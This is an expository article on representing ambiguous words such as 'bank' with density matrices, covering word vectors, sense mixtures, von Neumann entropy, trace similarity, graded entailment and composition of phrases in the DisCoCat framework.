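# Density matrices for word meaning: representing ambiguous words as mixtures of senses

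## Why is one vector per word a problem for ambiguous words?

Computational linguists usually represent a word's meaning as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that places the word at a point in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. Many words have more than one meaning, and a single point then has to represent all of them. Since about 2013, some researchers have proposed representing such words with density matrices instead. A density matrix is a square array of numbers that physicists use to describe systems whose state is uncertain, and it can represent several senses of a word with a probability for each.

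### From text to vectors

Word vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated it in the 1950s, after noticing that synonyms like *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur near the same words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates the hypothesis with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near *garlic*, *rice* and *salty sauces* will guess that it names a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* also occur near those words.

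The simplest way to turn the idea into numbers is to count. One picks some context words, goes through a large corpus and records how often each of them occurs within, say, four words of the target word. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. The usual measure of similarity between two rows is the cosine of the angle between them. To calculate it, the products of the matching entries are added up to give the dot product, which is then divided by the lengths of both vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Without the division, frequent words would look similar to everything because their counts are large. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they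 are perpendicular. The cosine is 0.018 for *cherry* and *information* and 0.996 for *digital* and *information*.

Count vectors are very long, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, most of them zero. Short vectors of 50 to 1,000 numbers work better in practice. Word2vec is a well-known program for learning them. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes its most used method, skip-gram with negative sampling. This method trains a classifier to tell whether one word is a genuine neighbour of another, then keeps the classifier's weights as the word vectors.

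It works like this. Every word starts with two random vectors, one for its role as a target and one for its role as a context word. When the text contains *apricot jam*, the algorithm takes *jam* as a positive example for *apricot* and draws a few noise words at random from the vocabulary, perhaps *matrix* and *Tolstoy*. It then adjusts the vectors so as to increase

log σ(c · w) + Σᵢ log σ(−nᵢ · w)

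Here w is the target vector of *apricot*, c is the context vector of *jam*, and each nᵢ is the context vector of a noise word. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. The first term grows as the dot product of *apricot* and *jam* increases, and the second grows as the dot products of *apricot* with the noise words decrease. Each step moves w a little towards c, in proportion to 1 − σ(c · w), and a little away from each nᵢ.

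This update causes a problem for ambiguous words because each spelling has only one vector, w. Every *bank* near *loan* moves the vector towards *loan*, and every *bank* near *river* moves the same vector towards *river*. After training, the vector is the same in every sentence, which is why linguists also call it a static embedding.

### Where the vector for "bank" ends up

*Bank* can mean a financial institution or the land beside a river, two unrelated concepts that share a spelling by historical accident. This kind of ambiguity is called homonymy. *Bank* can also mean the institution as a firm or the building the firm occupies, which are related senses of one word. This is called polysemy. *Open System Categorical Quantum Semantics in Natural Language Processing* (Piedeleu, Kartsaklis and colleagues, 2015) proposed density matrices for homonyms in particular because of this difference.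 Someone who says "I went to the bank" with money in mind refers to the firm and the building at once, so using one vector for both does little harm. But if a hearer doesn't know whether the speaker meant the financial institution or the riverbank, only one meaning is right, and the hearer can give each only a rough probability.

Homonymy and polysemy are hard to separate in practice. *RAW-C* (2021), a data set of 115 ambiguous English words in sentences, mentions two common tests, a shared etymology and a conceptual relation between the meanings. These can disagree, since senses with a common origin sometimes diverge in meaning. The data set therefore uses two dictionaries, and counts a word as a homonym if its meanings have separate entries, like *bat* (animal, club), and as polysemous if they share one, like *lamb* (animal, meat). It has 38 homonyms, 74 polysemous words, and three words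 whose two meanings neither dictionary distinguished. In the language overall, polysemy is much more common than homonymy, according to *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021). Many computer science papers use "polysemy" for both, so "ambiguous word" is the safer general term.

A small calculation shows what one vector does to a homonym. Take a space with two dimensions, one for financial contexts and one for riverside contexts. Let the financial sense of *bank* be (1, 0) and the river sense (0, 1), and suppose that 80% of occurrences are financial. If the vector of the word is the average over its occurrences, it is

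0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2)

The vector (0.8, 0.2) for *bank* has a cosine of 0.97 with the financial sense and 0.24 with the river sense, so the rarer sense has nearly disappeared. If the two senses were equally common, the vector would be (0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of 0.71 to each, and would represent neither well. The vector (0.8, 0.2) also doesn't show that the word is ambiguous, because a word with a single meaning, such as *insurer* in a corpus with many texts about floods, could have the same vector.

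For count vectors, the vector of an ambiguous word is exactly the frequency-weighted average of its sense vectors, up to scale, because the counts of the senses add up. This is less obvious for methods like word2vec, whose training is not linear. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (where "polysemy" includes homonymy), Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) proved that, under a simplified model of how text is generated, the vector of a two-sense word approaches this average as the corpus grows. They also tested this on artificial ambiguous words, made by replacing both words in a random pair with one new token. With vectors from GloVe, another static method, the learned and predicted vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 for 1,000 such pairs and 0.77 for 30,000. The average is therefore a decent approximation, but a worse one when a large part of the vocabulary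 is ambiguous.

Giving an ambiguous word a single vector can also distort the vectors of other words. In *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*, Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2015) give the example of *plant*. The distance between *pollen* and *refinery* cannot exceed the sum of their distances to *plant*, so training that places *plant* close to both must also bring them close to each other. In their survey *From Word to Sense Embeddings*, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2018) describe the same effect with *mouse*, which draws *rat* and *screen* together, and call the general problem the "meaning conflation deficiency". An exact average would not cause this distortion. The point (0.8, 0.2), for example, lies on the straight line between the two senses of *bank*, so the senses can stay as far apart as before. Distortion begins when training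 pulls the word closer to both senses than that line allows.

It is less clear how much this matters in a working system. In *One Representation per Word*, Kober, Weeds and colleagues (2017) compared models with one vector per word against models with several, on phrase similarity and on telling word senses apart in context. The single vectors did as well or better, and adding the vectors of the words in a phrase recovered the right sense surprisingly often. The toy example suggests why. If *river* has the vector (0, 1), then *river* plus *bank* gives (0.8, 1.2), whose cosine is 0.83 with the river sense and 0.55 with the financial one. Addition can therefore produce a useful phrase vector, but it doesn't select a sense of *bank*. The sum still contains the full financial component, 0.8, and the shift came from *river* alone, which would have added the same amount to any other word's vector.

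### Earlier remedies

One remedy is to give each sense its own vector. In *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination*, Schütze (1998) added up the vectors of the words surrounding each occurrence of an ambiguous word, giving more weight to topic-specific words. He then clustered these context vectors and used each cluster's centre as a sense vector. A new occurrence gets the sense whose vector is nearest to its context vector. Schütze tested this on ten real ambiguous words and ten artificial ones in newspaper text. With two clusters per word, his best configuration sorted about 90% of occurrences correctly. It reached 95% for *suit* (lawsuit, clothes), compared with 57% for always guessing the more common sense. For *train* it reached 73%, no better than that guessing strategy, because *train* in the sense of teaching can occur in an article on almost any subject.

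Neelakantan and colleagues built the clustering into skip-gram. Their model keeps several vectors for each word (three, for example), picks the one whose cluster of past contexts best matches the current context, and updates only that one. A variant adds a new sense whenever a context resembles none of the word's existing clusters, so the number of senses can differ from word to word.

Their results also show that the gain came from using several senses together rather than choosing one. The models rated the similarity of two words in given sentences, and were scored by rank correlation with human ratings, times 100. Ordinary skip-gram, with one vector of 300 numbers per word, scored 65.2. The three-sense model scored 69.3 when it averaged over all pairs of senses, weighted by how well each sense fitted its sentence. When it used only the single best sense of each word, it scored 57.3, well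 below skip-gram.

That is awkward for a second family of methods, which choose a sense for each word before composition, the step that computes a phrase's representation from those of its words. According to *Syntax-Aware Multi-Sense Word Embeddings for Deep Compositional Models of Meaning* (2015), choosing first gave very positive results where composition consists of simple algebra on vectors and tensors. For neural networks the evidence is less clear. *Investigating the Role of Prior Disambiguation in Deep-learning Compositional Models of Meaning* (2014) reports a positive effect, but the 2015 paper cites it as evidence of minimal benefits for one type of network. Choosing first also requires extra computation, as Meyer and Lewis (2020) point out in *Modelling Lexical Ambiguity with Density Matrices*, because the right sense of each word depends on those of the others. A sentence of ten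 words with three senses each allows 59,049 combinations. A wrong choice also can't be corrected later, because the discarded senses are not used to compute the phrase's representation.

Contextual embeddings have largely displaced static ones. A language model such as BERT computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the whole sentence around it. It learns to do this by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. *Bank* therefore has different vectors in a sentence about loans and a sentence about fishing. *Shades of meaning* (2023), a study of ambiguous words in BERT, identifies this as the model's substantial advance over word2vec. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* cites promising results on homonyms and notes that researchers have studied polysemy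 in these models much less. However, a contextual model has no entry for the word *bank* that contains its senses. To find out which senses the model distinguishes, someone has to collect many occurrences, cluster their vectors and interpret the clusters.

### What a better representation would have to do

Density matrices are meant to keep all the senses of a word until the context decides between them, and to leave those senses open to inspection along the way. Piedeleu and colleagues want composition itself to resolve the ambiguity of a homonym, with no separate step that picks a sense. They also hope, for example, to measure how much ambiguity is left when *bank* becomes *river bank*, which requires a representation that includes the weights of the senses.

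Two terms are useful for judging whether a method meets these demands. The senses of a word are **separable** in a representation if a simple test can tell them apart, such as a cosine threshold or a straight line between two groups of vectors. A representation is **inspectable** if a person can list the senses and their weights from it. Neither property guarantees the other. BERT's vectors for *bank* may fall into two clean groups, which makes the senses separable, but no single vector contains a list of them. A table that gives two senses with weights 0.8 and 0.2 is inspectable even if the sense vectors are too similar for a simple test to tell apart.

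### Outer product, trace and eigenvectors

Defining a density matrix requires three ideas from linear algebra. The outer product of a vector with itself is a square table of the products of every pair of its entries, including each entry with itself. For the vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the rows are (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).

The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, from top left to bottom right. Here it is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For the outer product of a vector with itself, the trace equals the vector's squared length.

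An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that, when multiplied by the matrix, gives the same vector times a number, called its eigenvalue. The matrix above has the eigenvector (0.6, 0.8) with eigenvalue 1 and the eigenvector (0.8, −0.6) with eigenvalue 0, and the eigenvalues add up to the trace. In a symmetric matrix, which stays the same when its rows and columns swap places, eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, but the sense vectors of a word need not be.

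## How does a mixture of senses differ from a sum of senses?

A sum of senses adds the sense vectors of a word together and ends with one vector. A mixture of senses takes the outer product of each sense vector with itself, multiplies it by the probability of that sense, and adds up the resulting tables. The total is a density matrix. If a word has sense vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1, its density matrix is

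ρ = p₁v₁v₁ᵀ + p₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …

where vvᵀ stands for the outer product of v with itself. Meyer and Lewis, for example, suppose that *bright* means *shiny* twice as often as *clever*. Its matrix is then two thirds of the outer product for *shiny* plus one third of the outer product for *clever*.

John von Neumann introduced density matrices in 1932 to describe statistical mixtures of quantum states (Zwart and Coecke, 2018, *Double Dilation ≠ Double Mixing (extended abstract)*). A density matrix that comes from a single vector is a pure state, and one that needs two or more vectors is a mixed state.

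### Three conditions and a probability rule

Every density matrix is symmetric, has no negative eigenvalues, and has a trace of 1. Conversely, any matrix with these three properties is a probability-weighted sum of outer products, because its eigenvectors can serve as the vectors and its eigenvalues as the probabilities. Physicists allow complex numbers and require the matrix to be Hermitian, the complex counterpart of symmetric, but most word models use real numbers.

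These conditions allow the matrix to supply probabilities. Take a test direction, which is any vector t of length 1, and let P be its outer product ttᵀ. The score of the word along t is

tr(ρP) = p₁(t · v₁)² + p₂(t · v₂)² + …

where tr means the trace. In physics this score is the probability that a measurement finds the system in state t. For a word, it is the squared cosine between t and each sense, averaged over the senses by probability. No score can be negative, since no eigenvalue is, and the scores along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the trace, 1.

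### Two matrices for "bank"

Suppose *bank* has a financial sense, money = (1, 0), with probability 0.7, and a riverside sense, river = (0, 1), with probability 0.3. The mixture is the density matrix with rows (0.7, 0) and (0, 0.3).

A comparable sum must use the square roots of the mixture's weights, because the probability rule squares them. The sum vector is (√0.7, √0.3), or about (0.837, 0.548), and it has length 1. Its outer product with itself has the rows (0.7, 0.458) and (0.458, 0.3). The diagonal is the same as the mixture's, but the sum also has nonzero off-diagonal entries, each equal to √0.7 × √0.3.

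| | Mixture | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Score along money, (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Score along river, (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score along (1, 1)/√2 | 0.5 | 0.958 |
| Score along (1, −1)/√2 | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| Eigenvalues | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 and 0 |
| Von Neumann entropy | 0.611 | 0 |
| Similarity to itself | 0.58 | 1 |

The two matrices give the same scores when tested for either sense alone. They differ along (1, 1)/√2, a direction that might represent *flood insurance*, a term used in both financial and river contexts. Each sense on its own scores 0.5 there, so if *bank* has one sense or the other, it must also score 0.5, whatever the probabilities are. The mixture does score 0.5, but the sum scores 0.958, which no weighted average of the two senses' scores can produce. The sum behaves like a word with a single meaning that is partly financial and partly about rivers, which makes it very close to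 *flood insurance*.

The off-diagonal entries account for the whole difference. Along any direction t, the score of the sum is

0.7(t · money)² + 0.3(t · river)² + 2 × 0.458 × (t · money)(t · river)

The first two terms are the score of the mixture. The third is a cross term that involves both senses, and physicists call its effect interference. It adds 0.458 along (1, 1)/√2 and subtracts 0.458 along (1, −1)/√2. Polarised light shows the same effect. If 70% of the photons in a beam are horizontally polarised and 30% vertically, half the beam passes through a polarising filter set at 45 degrees. If every photon has the polarisation (√0.7, √0.3), 95.8% of the beam passes through.

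There are also cases between a mixture and a sum. With 0.7 and 0.3 on the diagonal, the off-diagonal entry can take any value from −0.458 to 0.458. Outside that range, the matrix would have a negative eigenvalue, and so some test direction would have a negative probability.

The off-diagonal entries have this meaning only when the axes are the senses themselves. If the axes are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 instead, the same mixture has the rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5). The dimensions of trained word vectors rarely correspond to senses, so a nonzero off-diagonal entry in a trained matrix doesn't show that the matrix represents a sum of senses rather than a mixture. The eigenvalues are a safer guide because they are the same for any choice of perpendicular axes.

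Ordinary word vectors are a slightly different kind of sum, an average of the senses weighted by their probabilities. For *bank* this gives (0.7, 0.3), or (0.919, 0.394) after scaling to length 1. The squaring rule then gives the two senses scores of 0.845 and 0.155, so the average also understates the rarer sense.

### Entropy and similarity

Von Neumann entropy condenses the eigenvalues into one number for how mixed a state is. It is

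S(ρ) = −(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + …)

where the λs are the eigenvalues, ln is the natural logarithm, and an eigenvalue of 0 contributes nothing. A pure state has one eigenvalue of 1 and therefore entropy 0. The mixture for *bank* has −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611. The maximum in n dimensions is ln n, which is 0.693 for two, and a word reaches it when all the eigenvalues are equal.

Entropy depends on how similar the senses are as well as on their probabilities. Suppose the second sense of a word is (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0, 1), so that its cosine with the first is 0.8. With the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the eigenvalues become 0.918 and 0.082, and the entropy falls from 0.611 to 0.285. Low entropy can therefore mean that one sense dominates or that the senses resemble each other.

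For example, Piedeleu and colleagues divided 30,000 contexts of *vessel* into 24,070 for ships and 5,930 for blood vessels, or about 80 to 20. If the sense vectors were perpendicular, the entropy would be 0.50, but the reported entropy is 0.25. If that figure comes from the same two clusters, the sense vectors have a cosine of about 0.77. Such overlap is unsurprising because the researchers built the vectors from ratios of word frequencies, which are never negative.

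To compare two words, researchers usually multiply their matrices and take the trace, tr(ρσ). Blacoe, Kashefi and Lapata (2013) derived this measure in *A Quantum-Theoretic Approach to Distributional Semantics* by comparing every use of one word with every use of the other. For each pair of uses, they squared the inner product and multiplied it by the probabilities of both uses, then added up the results. The total equals tr(ρσ), which can be computed without knowing which uses or senses went into either matrix, even though infinitely many different mixtures can usually produce the same matrix.

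Oddly, this measure makes *bank* less similar to itself (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58) than to an unambiguous word for its financial sense (0.7). A maximally mixed word in n dimensions has a self-similarity of only 1/n. Owers, Shutova and Lewis (2024) defend this in *Density Matrices for Metaphor Understanding*, arguing that the word's meaning is undetermined without context, so two instances of it could have different senses. For *bank*, 0.58 is the probability that two occurrences picked at random have the same sense.

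The probability of a shared sense, tr(ρσ), is a reasonable way to compare occurrences, but it is awkward for finding a word's nearest neighbours because an ambiguous word may not come first in its own list. Dividing tr(ρσ) by the square root of tr(ρ²) × tr(σ²), as the cosine does for vectors, restores a self-similarity of 1, but the result is no longer the probability of a shared sense.

### Homonyms as mixed states, polysemous words as pure ones

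Piedeleu and colleagues proposed using mixed and pure states to distinguish homonyms from polysemous words. Their model represents a homonym as a mixed state, with a probability for each unrelated meaning, and a polysemous word as a pure state, with one vector for all its related senses.

Piedeleu and colleagues observe that dictionaries agree fairly well on how many unrelated meanings *bank* has, but divide its related senses in different and overlapping ways. They conclude that the related senses belong to one coherent concept, which a speaker can intend as a whole. With unrelated meanings, the hearer is unsure which one the speaker intended. Physicists use a mixed state to represent a similar kind of uncertainty, where a system has a definite state but the observer doesn't know which.

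Some psychological evidence supports treating homonyms and polysemous words differently. In *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, Trott and Bergen (2023) review experiments in which people recognised homonyms more slowly than polysemous words, possibly because unrelated meanings compete. Other experiments they review count against representing a polysemous word with a single vector. For instance, people who had seen *wrapping paper* were worse at recognising *paper* in *liberal paper* than in *shredded paper*, which suggests that related senses are distinct enough to affect memory.

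The boundary between homonymy and polysemy is also graded. Trott and Bergen discuss the verb *paint*, which can apply to a portrait, a landscape, stripes in a car park or make-up on a face, and standard linguistic tests disagree about where one sense ends and the next begins. In the human ratings in *RAW-C*, the median relatedness of two uses was 4 for the same sense, 2 for different senses of a polysemous word, and 0 for different meanings of a homonym, but ratings also varied with subtle differences in context that these categories don't capture. Trott and Bergen's two experiments fitted best with a hybrid account, in which people have distinct senses located in a continuous space of meanings.

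A strict version of the proposal would also apply to few words. Trott and Bergen cite estimates that about 7% of English words are homonyms and 84% are polysemous. If only homonyms are mixed states, most ambiguous words still have a single vector, with the drawbacks a single vector has for representing separate senses.

In practice, Piedeleu and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to group a word's contexts by similarity. They treat each group as one coherent meaning and count the word as a homonym if it has more than one group. This doesn't reliably separate meanings that share a word by historical accident from related senses. Their test nouns were *organ*, *vessel*, *queen*, *nail* and *bank*, and most of these have historically related senses. The chess piece and the queen bee are named after the monarch, and the nails of fingers and of carpentry descend from one Old English word. The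 ship cluster for *vessel* also seems to include the container sense, since *pottery* and *sherd* are among its typical words.

Meyer and Lewis set the number of senses even more mechanically. One of their models chooses a number of clusters from two to ten for each word, and their best model uses a fixed number, five or ten, for every word. Neither model can give a word just one sense unless the learned sense vectors coincide.

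The mathematics doesn't require a sharp boundary between polysemy and homonymy. A mixture of similar sense vectors is nearly pure, as the example with a cosine of 0.8 showed, so a model could represent polysemy as a mixture with low entropy and homonymy as one with higher entropy. Owers and colleagues already use mixtures for conventional metaphors such as *bright student*, where the second sense of *bright* grew out of the first.

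### Three meanings of "superposition"

The word "superposition" causes confusion here because researchers use it for three different things.

In quantum theory, a superposition is a sum of state vectors, scaled to length 1, such as (√0.7, √0.3). It is a pure state, and Piedeleu and colleagues stress that such a sum does not represent a mixed state. Blacoe and colleagues use "superposition" more loosely. They compare the meanings of *pen* to an electron in a superposition of locations, although their model represents words with density matrices, which can be mixed.

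In research on word vectors, "superposition" refers to the sum of a word's senses in an ordinary static embedding. Arora and colleagues use the term this way, as do Owers and colleagues, who write that standard word vectors form a superposition of all the senses. The arithmetic resembles the quantum case, but the weights follow from how often each sense occurs in the corpus, and their squares need not represent probabilities.

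In neural network research, feature superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. For example, three features can't all have perpendicular directions in a network with two dimensions. A sum of senses is different because it combines senses into one vector, whether or not their directions overlap. The two senses of *bank* in the example are perpendicular, so their sum involves no feature superposition.

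### Other readings of the same matrix

Blacoe and colleagues let the vectors in a density matrix stand for instances of use, a choice the formula leaves open. Their program reads a grammatically parsed corpus and turns each occurrence of a word into a vector for its grammatical neighbours, such as the verb it is the object of and the adjectives that modify it. The program sums the vectors from the same document, on the assumption that a word keeps one usage throughout a document. It then forms a mixture across documents by taking the outer product of each document's summed vector with itself and adding the results.

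The toy example has one document about seeing two angry jaguars and another about buying a nice new jaguar and liking it. The two sentences about the car share a document, so they produce cross terms with each other but none with the document about the animal. The similarity of *jaguar* to *elephant* is 0.05, and it comes entirely from another mention in the corpus of someone seeing two angry elephants.

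Blacoe and colleagues trained the model on the British National Corpus, which has about 100 million words, and compared its similarity scores with human ratings of word pairs. The rank correlation was 0.535, against 0.433 for the best of three vector models. For word association it was 0.185 against 0.151. It is unclear how much the density matrices contributed, because the researchers tuned their own model on part of each data set but took the other models' settings from earlier work. They also mention a vector model trained on Wikipedia that reached 0.713 to 0.769 on the similarity task.

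In a third reading, the vectors are examples of a concept. *Graded Entailment for Compositional Distributional Semantics* (Bankova, Coecke and colleagues, 2016) represents *pet* as 0.9 times the outer product for *cat* plus 0.1 times that for *tarantula*, because cats are more typical pets. Here the mixture means that the word is general. The paper uses such mixtures to model entailment between words. For example, *dog* entails *animal* completely but entails *pet* only to a degree, since some dogs are working dogs.

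The natural test for whether A entails B is that B − A has no negative eigenvalues, a relation called the Löwner order. Two different density matrices can never pass this test. Both have trace 1, so the eigenvalues of their difference add up to 0, and at least one must be negative. Bankova and colleagues therefore developed a graded measure. *Conversational Negation using Worldly Context in Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2021) defines the strength of the entailment as the largest k, between 0 and 1, for which B − kA has no negative eigenvalues. If *cat* and *tarantula* are perpendicular, *cat* entails *pet* with strength 0.9 and *tarantula* entails it with strength 0.1.

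This works less well for broad concepts. If *animal* is an equal mixture of *cat* and *tarantula*, each of those words entails *animal* with a strength of only 0.5, although every cat is an animal. The 2021 paper cites an alternative by van de Wetering, which scales each matrix so that its largest eigenvalue is 1. *Animal* then has 1 in both diagonal positions, and both words entail it fully. However, the trace is no longer 1, and the entries are no longer probabilities.

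### Nested density matrices

The same density matrix can represent either ambiguity or generality. An entropy of 0.611 could belong to a word with two unrelated meanings or to an unambiguous word for a category with two kinds of member. Piedeleu and colleagues sketched a way to represent both, which Ashoush and Coecke (2016) developed in *Dual Density Operators and Natural Language Meaning*.

Ashoush and Coecke apply the density matrix construction twice. They first make a density matrix for each unambiguous meaning by mixing its examples. They then write each matrix as one long vector, take the outer product of that vector with itself, and add up the results for the different meanings. Their example is *Beirut*, which can mean a city, with the neighbourhoods Ashrafieh and Monot as examples, or a band, with its members Zach and Paul as examples. An ordinary mixture of all four would look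 the same as one general concept with four examples. The nested version preserves the grouping because it has entries that pair Ashrafieh with Monot and Zach with Paul, but none that pair a neighbourhood with a musician. It also needs n⁴ numbers, where an ordinary density matrix needs n². Ashoush and Coecke describe the example as a proof of concept and say the method still needs empirical evidence.

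Nesting also raises a mathematical problem, because there are two ways to obtain a density matrix. One is to mix senses, and the other is to start with a single vector for a larger system and discard part of it. For *bank*, the larger vector could be √0.7 times money paired with a loan context plus √0.3 times river paired with a fishing context. Discarding the contexts leaves a matrix with 0.7 and 0.3 on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries equal to 0.458 times the cosine of the angle between the two contexts. The result is the mixture if the contexts are perpendicular and the sum if they are identical.

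Mixing once and discarding once produce the same set of matrices. But Zwart and Coecke proved that mixing twice produces only some of the objects that discarding twice does. A nested model of meaning therefore has to specify which construction it uses.

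## How are density matrices combined into the meaning of a phrase?

Deriving the meaning of *river bank* from the matrices of *river* and *bank* requires a rule for combining them. Most research on such rules starts from DisCoCat, the categorical compositional distributional model, in which the grammar of a sentence determines how to multiply the representations of its words. Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010) introduced it for ordinary vectors in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, and Piedeleu and colleagues extended it to density matrices.

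### From grammar to multiplication

DisCoCat uses a pregroup grammar, a system by the mathematician Joachim Lambek that gives every word a type. There are two basic types here, n for nouns and s for sentences. A transitive verb such as *likes* has the type nʳ s nˡ, which means that it forms a sentence with one noun on its left and another on its right. An n cancels with an nʳ that follows it, and an nˡ cancels with an n that follows it. For "John likes Mary" this gives

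n (nʳ s nˡ) n → s nˡ n → s

Only s is left, so the words form a sentence. "John Mary likes" reduces no further than n s nˡ, so it isn't a sentence.

The type also determines what kind of array represents the word, with one index for each basic type. A noun is a vector. An adjective has the type n nˡ, because it takes a noun on its right and gives back a noun, so it is a matrix. A transitive verb is a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with three indices. Whenever two types cancel, the model contracts the matching indices, which means that it multiplies the entries that share an index value and adds up the products. Multiplying a matrix by a vector is the simplest case. The sentence vector for "John likes Mary" is

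sentenceⱼ = Σᵢ Σₖ Johnᵢ × likesᵢⱼₖ × Maryₖ

The index j belongs to the type s, which has nothing to cancel with, so it remains.

In a toy example, Coecke and colleagues give each person an axis and give the sentence space two axes, true and false. For each pair of people, the tensor for *likes* contains the vector for true if the first likes the second, and the vector for false otherwise. Contracting it with John and Mary gives the vector for that pair. Meanings can also have degrees. If *likes* is three quarters *loves* plus one quarter *hates*, and John loves Mary, then "John likes Mary" becomes ¾ true + ¼ false. Its dot product with "John loves Mary" is 0.75. The words *does not* swap the two axes, so "John does not like Mary" becomes ¼ true + ¾ false.

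These sentences have different grammatical structures, but their vectors lie in the same space, so they can be compared. An earlier proposal by Clark and Pulman paired each word vector with a vector for its grammatical role, and allowed comparisons only between sentences with the same structure.

Ordinary vectors still don't work well for ambiguous words. Suppose the adjective *flooded* has the matrix with rows (0.2, 0) and (0, 1), which shrinks the financial part of a noun. Multiplying this matrix by the sum of senses for *bank*, (0.837, 0.548), gives (0.167, 0.548). The river part is now larger than the financial part, but the phrase is still a single vector, which doesn't show whether any ambiguity is left.

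### Doubling

Piedeleu and colleagues adapted the model using the CPM construction, which Peter Selinger had introduced for quantum physics and which is named after the completely positive maps it produces. Selinger stated it in category theory, but the arithmetic is simple. Every index now occurs twice, so a noun vector v becomes the outer product vvᵀ. An adjective with matrix K becomes the operation that turns a noun's density matrix ρ into KρKᵀ, applying K once to each index of ρ.

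The same pregroup reductions still apply because a reduction only specifies which indices to contract, and the doubled model contracts both copies in the same pattern. Doubling each step gives the same result as doubling the whole calculation, because applying K and then L gives L(KρKᵀ)Lᵀ, which equals (LK)ρ(LK)ᵀ. If all the words are unambiguous, the result is therefore the outer product of the original model's sentence vector with itself.

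The difference appears when a word is a mixture. The adjective acts on each sense separately and multiplies its weight by the squared length of the resulting vector, so a sense that doesn't fit the context loses weight. When *flooded* acts on *bank*, the squared length is 0.04 for the financial sense and 1 for the river sense. The diagonal of the mixture changes from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.028 and 0.3, or 0.085 and 0.915 after division by the trace.

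Adjectives and verbs can be ambiguous too. Such a word has several matrices K₁, K₂ and so on, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and acts on a noun as

ρ → q₁K₁ρK₁ᵀ + q₂K₂ρK₂ᵀ + …

Operations of this form are the completely positive maps. They never produce a negative eigenvalue, even when they act on only part of a larger system. Sentences require this guarantee because a verb's matrix covers the subject and object together, and a word that modifies the object acts on only part of that matrix. Transposition, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns, is not completely positive. It leaves a symmetric matrix unchanged, but applying it to only one half of a closely linked pair can produce an eigenvalue of −0.5, and so a negative probability.

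Adjectives and verbs meet the condition automatically. Each eigenvector of an adjective's density matrix has two noun indices, so its entries can be arranged as a matrix K, and contracting the adjective with a noun gives exactly the formula above. The representations are larger, however, since a transitive verb has six indices instead of three.

### "Queen rules" and "queen rules England"

Piedeleu and colleagues illustrate the model with an example that uses only the numbers 0 and 1, with the convention that 1 + 1 = 1. Vectors then behave like sets, and the sentence space again has the axes true and false. *Queen* is a mixture of Elizabeth II, the rock band and the chess piece. The verb *rule* is unambiguous and has three entries:

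| Subject | Object | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| the band | none | true |
| chess | none | false |
| Elizabeth II | England | true |

The band's entry is true because *rule* can also mean "be the best".

"Queen rules" has no object, so the calculation discards the object index. The monarch (Elizabeth II) and band senses of "queen" then give true, and the chess sense gives false. The resulting matrix has 1 in both diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere, which is a mixture of true and false, so the sentence is ambiguous. In "queen rules England", only the entry for Elizabeth II matches the object, so the other two senses contribute nothing and the sentence is true and unambiguous.

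The paper attributes the ambiguity of "queen rules" to both the band and the monarch being able to rule. But both senses make the sentence true, so the sentence would be pure without the chess piece. The sentence space contains only truth values, so a mixture in it represents doubt about whether the sentence is true. A hearer could be sure that it is true and still not know which queen it is about. The sentence space would need more dimensions to represent that kind of doubt.

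### Marsden's criticism of doubling

Marsden (2017) accepts in *Ambiguity and Incomplete Information in Categorical Models of Language* that doubling works well for vector spaces, but argues that it is not a satisfactory way to introduce mixtures elsewhere, particularly in the setting of the "queen" example, where arithmetic uses only 0 and 1.

One problem is that a mixture of two different pure states can itself be pure. Piedeleu and colleagues use the sum of true and false for a sentence whose truth the context doesn't settle. The outer product of this sum has a 1 in every position. Mixing it with true adds a 1 where there already is one, which changes nothing because 1 + 1 = 1 in this model. A word with one sense that makes the sentence true and another that leaves it undecided would therefore not count as ambiguous. The model also can't include probabilities. If *bank* has a 90% chance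 of being financial and a 10% chance of being a riverbank, the model can only represent that it is one or the other.

Marsden proposes listing a word's meanings explicitly. A word such as *bat* becomes a set of meanings or, if their probabilities are available, a probability distribution over them. Combining two words means combining every meaning of the first with every meaning of the second and multiplying the probabilities. A special value represents a word that the reader doesn't know, such as *logolepsy*, and any phrase containing such a word is also unknown. Marsden proves that these extensions preserve the structure that DisCoCat needs from a grammar, for sets and relations as well as vectors.

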